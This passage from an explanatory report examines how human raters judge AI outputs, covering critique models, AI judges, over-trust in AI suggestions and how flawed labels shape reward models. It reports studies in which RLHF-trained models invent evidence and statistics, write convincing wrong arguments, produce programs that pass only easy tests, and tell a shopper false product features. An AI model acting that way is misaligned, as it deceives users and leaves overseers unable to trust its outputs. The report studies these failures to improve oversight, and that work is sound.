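Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested critiques on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one. The contractors could use a model that looked for bugs, and were asked to choose bugs that it missed at least once in three tries. Other contractors then reviewed the code without knowing where the bugs were.

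These reviewers came from the group that rated responses for training ChatGPT. They had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code and consult manuals. They took a median of about 50 minutes per answer, yet caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than ChatGPT or CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques.

Time pressure therefore probably doesn't explain most of what the reviewers missed. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, followed by gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar Python libraries, and the difficulty of the bugs. Giving these reviewers a list of things to look at might have helped more than giving them another 50 minutes.

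The comparison has weaknesses that could favour either side. The contractors chose bugs that were hard for a model to find, which should have favoured the human reviewers. But CriticGPT had trained mostly on code with bugs inserted in the same way, and such bugs differ from the ones models make on their own. The code samples were also fairly short.

The models reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than people did. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them wrote more complete reviews than people working alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs and trivial problems than the model. They often deleted comments but less often added their own.

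McAleese and colleagues could make a critic report more problems, but then it also reported more false ones. In terms of the planted-error tests, this lowers the threshold for reporting errors without necessarily improving the ability to tell right from wrong. They didn't know which setting would produce the best training data, because finding out would have required collecting data and training a model at each one.

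Researchers also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a rater had labelled "flawless", most of which wasn't code. When CriticGPT identified a problem, a rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. Second raters who reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques gave similarly low ratings to only 6%.

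The two figures aren't a fair comparison, so they are weaker evidence of missed errors than they appear. The 24% comes only from answers in which the critic had already identified a problem. Some raters may also have believed critiques that were wrong, and the comparison doesn't separate them from raters who recognised a real error.

### Later tests with web search

A critic that works from memory can be wrong about the same facts as the model it criticises. Findeis and colleagues gave an AI judge web access through a fact-checking tool based on SAFE. They tested it on pairs of long factual responses written by a model, after adding errors by hand to one response in each pair.

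Three non-expert human raters judged every pair. They called 18% of pairs a tie, and in the rest they chose the response without added errors 76.8% of the time. If ties count as wrong, they were right on about 63% of pairs. An AI judge with a simple prompt was also right on 63%, and web checks raised that to 81%. When a longer prompt told the judge to write its own answer first, it was right on 78% without web checks and 80% with them.

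Better instructions therefore helped this judge almost as much as searching did. The test also favoured checking, because only the added errors made one response worse than the other. In normal work, a rater has to weigh errors against usefulness. Findeis and colleagues compared the judge with human raters but didn't show the raters its findings, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have used them well. They recommend using AI judges to complement human judgement instead of replacing it.

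### When raters take the model's word

A critique only helps if raters can tell when it is wrong. Beck and colleagues' experiment with the emissions tables is a large test of this ability, although raters checked figures instead of critiques. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, instead of using real AI output, so that they could control the errors.

They varied three things at random, which gave eight groups.

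| What varied | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting an error | Rater just marks the figure as wrong | Rater must also enter the correct figure |
| First three figures | All correct | All wrong |
| Bonus | None | £0.75 for the most accurate 10%, on top of £1.95 |

Only the last seven tables counted towards the results. Four of their figures were wrong and three were right.

Raters who had to enter the correct figure reported fewer errors, missing more of the wrong figures but also raising fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other raters, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. The extra work seems to have made raters more reluctant to report errors without making them better or worse at recognising them.

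Forms that ask for a correction, a source or a copied sentence only when the rater reports an error may encourage raters to answer "no error" because it is quicker. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct them. A project could also make both answers take the same effort by asking raters who report no error to copy the claim they were least sure about and link to a source for it.

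Neither the bonus nor the first three figures made a meaningful difference. Raters who had just seen three wrong figures in a row were no better at catching later errors, so a few bad examples in training may do little to stop raters trusting a tool too much.

An accuracy of 66% to 68% is low for this task, because someone who called every figure wrong would score 57%. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of error.

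| Error in the suggested figure | Caught by raters | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped digits | 82% | 18% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | 77% | 23% |
| Broke one of the rules for what counts | 31% | 69% |

Raters caught most errors they could find by comparing two numbers, but missed most errors that required understanding the rules, even though the rules were on the same page. On one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the reporting standards, and raters were right only 21% of the time. A critic that makes plausible mistakes about technical subjects could mislead raters in the same way.

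People who were sceptical of AI were more accurate than those with favourable attitudes, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. The researchers measured these attitudes a week before the task but didn't assign them at random, so sceptics may have differed in other ways too.

The experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so it can't show how much the suggestions changed people's accuracy. Raters might have made many of the same mistakes reading the tables on their own.

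### Using critiques without relying on them

The value of a critic depends on whether raters check its reports. Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses contain an error, and a critic reports a problem in 60 of those and in 270 of the 900 correct ones. Only 60 of its 330 reports (18%) are right. Raters who believed them all would mark 270 correct responses as wrong to catch 60 that contain errors.

At a minute per claim, checking one reported claim in each of the 330 responses would take five and a half hours, while checking 25 claims in each of the 1,000 responses would take more than 400. The critic could save a lot of work even though most of its reports are wrong, but only if raters check each report instead of trusting it. The other 40 errors are in responses where the critic found nothing, so raters still need to check some of those responses.

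Two precautions seem sensible, though none of these experiments tested them. Raters could give their own judgement before seeing the critique, so that the project team can see what changed their minds. The form could also show the doubtful sentence without the critic's explanation and ask the rater for a source.

A manager can test how much raters rely on critiques by running a planted-error test with and without them and adding some false critiques of correct claims. If raters catch more errors but also accept most of the false critiques, they are probably following the critic. A higher d-prime with critiques than without would show that the critiques help raters tell correct claims from errors.

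### Which remedy addresses which failure

No single remedy would have helped all three Suez raters. This table has a column for each of their failures. "Not seeing" means checking a claim and still missing the mistake.

| Remedy | Not reading | Not checking | Not seeing | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter responses | Less to skip | More time per claim | Little effect | Long responses go unjudged |
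| One response at a time | Less to remember | No time saved | Raters can't notice that two responses disagree | Less consistent scores |
| Separate fact-checkers | Little effect | Strong help | Helps if they know the subject | One checker's mistake reaches every rater |
| Clause-by-clause judgement | Raters must look at every clause | Helps if each verdict needs a source | Little effect | Omissions, emphasis and links between claims |
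| A random sample of claims | Raters must look at the sampled claims | Helps when errors are common | Little effect | Misses most single errors |
| Model critiques | Raters may read only what the critic reports | Shows which claims to check | Can help, as with the inserted bugs | False reports that raters may believe |

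## What happens when a model is trained on unchecked judgements

Even a well-designed task will produce some labels that favour a response with an error nobody caught. Those labels may make a ranking of models wrong, and a model trained on them may learn to write more responses like the ones raters preferred.

### From a missed error to a changed model

Three raters preferred the long Suez response with the false date to a shorter correct one. One such pair has little effect on the reward model, but if longer and more detailed responses win thousands of such pairs, it learns to give higher scores to length and detail, even on topics that no rater saw. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes reward models that memorise wrong patterns from bad labels. A model trained with such a reward model can then raise its score without writing better responses.

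Training can also enlarge a preference. Suppose raters choose the response with more names and dates 70% of the time, whether or not the dates are right. In the reward model's formula, that is a score gap of ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85. Developers usually train the model to raise its score but penalise it for drifting far from its starting point. In the standard theory, the best trade-off is

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap ÷ β)

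Here β is the strength of the penalty, and the odds are those of writing densely rather than plainly. If the model starts by writing densely 10% of the time, that share rises to 21% with β = 1, 38% with β = 0.5 and 77% with β = 0.25. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows how a moderate preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model. If dense responses contain more false claims, the model will make more false claims, even though no rater wanted them.

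Random mistakes do less harm than mistakes that raters share. If careful raters would choose the better response 90% of the time and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random, the better response is still chosen 74% of the time, so the reward model still learns to prefer it, but from a weaker signal. If raters miss the same kind of error in the same kind of response, they can choose the worse response most of the time, and collecting more labels only strengthens the reward model's preference for it.

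Real preference labels provide some evidence of this process. Hosking and colleagues reported preliminary signs that training on human feedback makes responses more assertive. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from the AI company Anthropic. Raters in that data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising a model against preference models sometimes made it less truthful. But neither result shows whether people find it harder to judge a model after training.

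### An experiment on judging a model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models with RLHF and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training.

In one task, the model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. Three to five people without a time limit had already decided which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all the tests (34 on average).

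For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, the public leaderboard. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. They chose two because people in a pilot study wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program. Passing the two tests correlated more strongly with human judgements (0.59) than true correctness did (0.49).

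The evaluators were better prepared than most raters. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge answers to the questions. They kept 35 after a training phase, removing those with very low accuracy, especially those who just agreed with the model. To judge the programs, they kept 10 of 20 students, after removing people who cheated or wrote careless tests. Nobody judged the same question twice or knew which version of the model had answered it.

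Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen, and ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned $3 for each correct judgement about a question and $1.50 for each wrong one. At three minutes each, someone who guessed would earn about $45 an hour and someone who was always right would earn $60. For programs, a judgement made with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. Unlike many preference raters, these evaluators were told to judge correctness and were paid more for getting it right.

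| | Wrong outputs accepted, before → after | All judgements that were wrong, before → after | Rise in overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

The models' answers became hardly any more correct. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points for the version trained on Arena votes. A developer who looked only at approval would have seen a clear improvement.

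The first column covers only items that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions can't explain the trained model's higher miss rate. Unsure evaluators counted as rejecting the answer, and counting them as missing the error instead would raise these miss rates.

Evaluators got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, and did not just accept more of both. The model was right on about half of the questions, so accepting more right and wrong answers in equal measure would have left the share of wrong judgements about the same, but that share rose by 7 to 16 points. The sample for each setting contained roughly 100 wrong answers. If each got one judgement, the 24-point rise in the miss rate for questions has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the rise is unlikely to be chance, but its size is uncertain.

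Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work as the earlier model's. They used the full three minutes on questions for both versions. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 on the earlier model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. Most evaluators made more mistakes with the trained model, from 71% to 90% of them depending on the setting.

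The model invented evidence both before and after training, but before training it often invented nonsense or argued for both answers at once. The trained model argued consistently and invented more convincing evidence. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of free access to research, and the evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The trained model's programs were also harder to read, which led evaluators to rely more on testing them. Wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, and one program that did so passed only 27% of the full set of tests.

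### Three minutes for a sixteen-minute text

A passage of 5,000 tokens has about 3,750 words and takes about 16 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average of 238 words a minute. An evaluator who spent all three minutes on the passage would read about a fifth of it and have no time for the question or the argument. Finishing in that time would require reading 1,250 words a minute, which is too fast for anyone to follow the text properly.

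Evaluators could still look for the sentences that mattered, which is often enough to settle a question about a passage. But the argument guided their search, and it came from the model they were judging. Confirming by eye that a quotation isn't in the passage is also slow. Bonuses couldn't fix this because the evaluators were already trying. They needed more time or a tool that checked quotations for them.

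### A critique of the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind the experiment and reran part of it. They argue that flaws in the set-up produced much of the measured effect, and that normal RLHF wouldn't have these flaws. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward a model for misleading people.

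Chandna and colleagues found two main problems with the question task. The first was that the training code cut each passage to roughly its first 480 tokens, a tenth of the average length, before showing it to the model. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened ones no longer settled the question. A model trained this way can't learn to answer most of the questions correctly, but it can still learn to write answers that sound correct.

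The other problem was that the reward model scored arguments about a story without access to the passage, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward model's inputs without the passage. But it also omits the passage from the trained model's inputs, although that model was given part of it, so readers couldn't have learned about either problem from the table.

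When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the resulting model also gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had published already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

They then fixed the version that used Arena votes. They gave both models the full story, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can take in much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's prompt to mark which quotations were really in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%.

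In a further run, they kept the newer model and prompts but went back to the shortened passages and hid the story from the reward model again. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, so access to the story clearly explains most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, and that fall was the pattern they had set out to explain. This weakens their claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the pattern, because changing the model or the prompts also removed it. They didn't test those two changes separately, and each run took eight high-end processors about three days.

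They didn't rerun the original study's human evaluation, so nobody knows how often people would accept the repaired model's remaining wrong answers. A model can become more accurate and still write more convincing arguments when it is wrong. They also didn't retrain the other question model or the programming model. They found that the programming task's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

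### The reply from Wen and colleagues

The first version of the critique, posted in December 2025, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues that the later conference version omits. They say they made the reward models flawed on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. They hid the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check a long text against every argument. They still call the effect on human evaluators unintended, because they neither prompted the model to deceive nor rewarded deception as such. They add that shortening long inputs is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to avoid it. They accept that others could draw the line between intended and unintended effects differently.

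Chandna and colleagues partly answer this in their critique. They point out that the earlier work Wen and colleagues cite also withheld the full text from judges, but gave them help, such as a tool that checked whether quotations were real. They also object that Wen and colleagues' paper didn't mention the missing passages.

The argument about supervision is reasonable up to a point. A reward model that can't see the passage resembles a rater who never opens a source, and it is useful to know how training on such a rater's judgements affects a model. But many real raters check something, so this is an extreme case. The reply is less convincing about the shortened passages. Withholding text from the model being trained mostly takes away its chance to improve by answering correctly, and doesn't imitate a rater's limits.

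### What the dispute leaves standing

Before any RLHF, evaluators accepted 41% and 47% of the wrong answers about passages, in three minutes each. The critique doesn't affect these figures, which come from people who had the passage in front of them. Guessing between the two possible answers would mean accepting half of the wrong ones, so careful, well-paid evaluators did only slightly better than chance. The figures apply to questions that both versions of the model got wrong, and to arguments from a small model with a strong tendency to answer B. They aren't a reliable estimate of the miss rate on a modern chatbot's responses, which a project would need to measure for itself.

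All sides agree that the evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers after this training, but they disagree about whether ordinary RLHF, in which the model and the reward model have the information they need, would have the same effect. The repaired run suggests that it might not in the question task, at least while the model can gain more by being right. The programming result is less affected by this disagreement, but it comes from ten evaluators and a reward based on two easy tests.

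In another experiment, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead. The models became more correct, and the miss rate rose much less. This result fits both sides' accounts. Accurate judgements therefore seem to reduce the problem, whatever caused it in the main experiment.

### A shopping assistant that knew the answer

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap without shortening any texts. The researchers trained small models to advise shoppers on products such as televisions. The model could see every product's features, but the shopper could learn them only by asking. A larger model played the shopper and chose which of two conversations it preferred, either straight after the advice or after learning whether the purchase met its needs.

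When models were trained on immediate feedback, customer satisfaction rose while the real value of the purchases fell. One model told a customer who needed a television with 8K resolution that two options had it, when neither did. The model had the correct information in its data, but the customer couldn't check the claim before giving feedback.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the trained assistants.

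| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (1 is the best possible, −1 the wrong product) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two assistants almost equally right after getting the advice, so a project that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Only ten people used each assistant in each of ten scenarios, and the products were invented. The training feedback also came from a simulated shopper, which may be easier to fool than a real one. The result is still a useful second example because it has none of the faults Chandna and colleagues found.

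### Comparing approval with verified correctness

A project can run the same comparison on its own model. It needs a copy of the model from before training, a sample of prompts that weren't in the training data, and people with enough time and good sources to establish which responses are correct. Raters then judge responses from both versions under their normal time limit, in random order, without knowing which version wrote what. Here are invented results for 200 prompts:

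| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verified as correct | 120 (60%) | 124 (62%) |
| Approved by raters | 136 (68%) | 156 (78%) |
| Wrong responses approved | 32 of 80 (40%) | 46 of 76 (61%) |
| Correct responses rejected | 16 of 120 (13%) | 14 of 124 (11%) |

Approval rose by 10 points and correctness by 2, so most of the apparent improvement comes from wrong responses that raters now accept. The miss rate rose by about 20 points in this sample, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way. Detecting a smaller rise requires several hundred wrong responses from each version.

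For preference labels, the equivalent of approval is how often raters prefer the trained model's response to the earlier model's. The verifiers count the serious errors in both. If raters increasingly prefer the trained model while the error count stays flat, its responses may really be clearer or more useful, so someone should read a sample of the winning responses before concluding that the model is misleading people.

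Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who spot-checks a few responses can be misled in the same way as the evaluators. Anyone checking responses therefore has to look things up rather than rely on whether a response seems right.

The critique suggests some easier checks to run first. The project can count how many prompts the software cuts short, confirm that the reward model receives any document the response is about, and check the distribution of the trained model's answers. If the model answers B to nearly everything, the problem is clear without a human study. Plotting the reward model's score against verified correctness during training also takes no rater time, and a score that climbs while correctness stays flat is a reason to stop and investigate.

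### Rechecking suspect labels

A project that doubts its existing labels can try to repair them before training, and removing some is common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dropped 151 of its 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. But a warning sign such as a very fast judgement is useful only if the labels it flags are wrong, which a project can find out by having someone recheck a sample.

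Suppose 500 of a project's 10,000 labels were made so quickly that the raters would have had to read more than 1,000 words a minute. People with plenty of time rejudge 100 of these and 100 of the rest, without seeing the original labels or knowing which group each pair came from. They overturn 35 of the fast labels and 15 of the others. Speed is a useful warning sign, since the fast labels are more than twice as likely to be wrong. But if those rates hold across the project, about 175 of the fast labels and 1,425 of the rest are wrong, so deleting every fast label would remove only 11% of the wrong ones. Most of the wrong labels would have come from people who, like the second Suez rater, took a normal amount of time and checked nothing.

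The recheck needs different people or more time, because the same raters working under the same conditions would probably miss the same errors.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Ghafouri and colleagues describe two main ways to use such information in training. The project can exclude raters or items that fail a check, which is simple but may discard good labels along with bad ones. They consider this most suitable when the problems are concentrated in identifiable raters or items. Otherwise the project can keep every label and give doubtful ones a smaller weight. Training a reward model means minimising

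loss = −Σ w × ln P(chosen response over rejected response)

where w is 1 for an ordinary label and lower for a suspect one. Suppose 1,000 labels cover pairs in which the longer response has a serious error. Skimmers gave 300 of them and chose the flawed response 80% of the time. The other 700 labels chose it 40% of the time. Overall, the flawed response wins 52% of the labels. If each skimmer's label gets a weight of 0.25, that falls to 44%, and the reward model learns to prefer the correct response.

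Down-weighting helps only when the remaining raters usually choose the better response. If they had chosen the flawed response 55% of the time, the same weights would only reduce its share from 63% to 57%, and the reward model would still learn the wrong preference.

There is little evidence on what down-weighting fast judgements does to a trained model. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *ResponseRank*, but they started from the opposite assumption. Research on decision-making has found that people often choose faster when they have a strong preference, so a quick label may be especially reliable. They trained reward models on MultiPref, which has four labels for each of about 10,000 response pairs, and tested several signs of a strong preference. They compared labelling times only between judgements by the same rater on texts of similar length.

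| Signal of a strong preference | Result on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 points better than ordinary training |
| Rater said the preference was clear, not slight | 0.6 points better, which could be chance |
| Fast judgement | Performed poorly |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that time was a poor signal because raters also spent it writing reasons and answering other questions. Some fast labels may also have come from strong preferences and others from skimming, so that the two effects cancelled out. Either way, the result is a reason not to raise or lower a label's weight based on speed alone. It is safer to lower the weight only of labels made too fast for anyone to have read the text, and to exempt pairs in which one response is plainly bad from its first lines.

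Reward models that used rater agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. But unanimous raters can all have missed the same error, so a project should check accuracy on a sample of its unanimous pairs before weighting pairs by agreement.

### Programs that look for wrong labels

Some training methods try to identify wrong labels automatically. *PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is reversed. When its developers deliberately flipped 20% of the labels, the method gave a flipped label a higher probability than an untouched one about 73% of the time. This is much better than chance, but the method would still flag many correct labels.

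Random flips are also easier to deal with than missed errors, because a flipped label tends to contradict the labels on similar pairs, while a label from a rater who missed a plausible false date agrees with those from everyone else who missed one. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) similarly argues that the chance of a wrong label depends on the content of the pair. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) also tests flips that depend on length, which is closer to the real problem, but it flips labels to favour shorter responses, and raters who skim seem more likely to favour longer ones.

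A program that flags labels that disagree with the rest could therefore flag the label from the one rater who found the error. Someone should check a sample of the flagged labels against sources before the program reverses or discards them.
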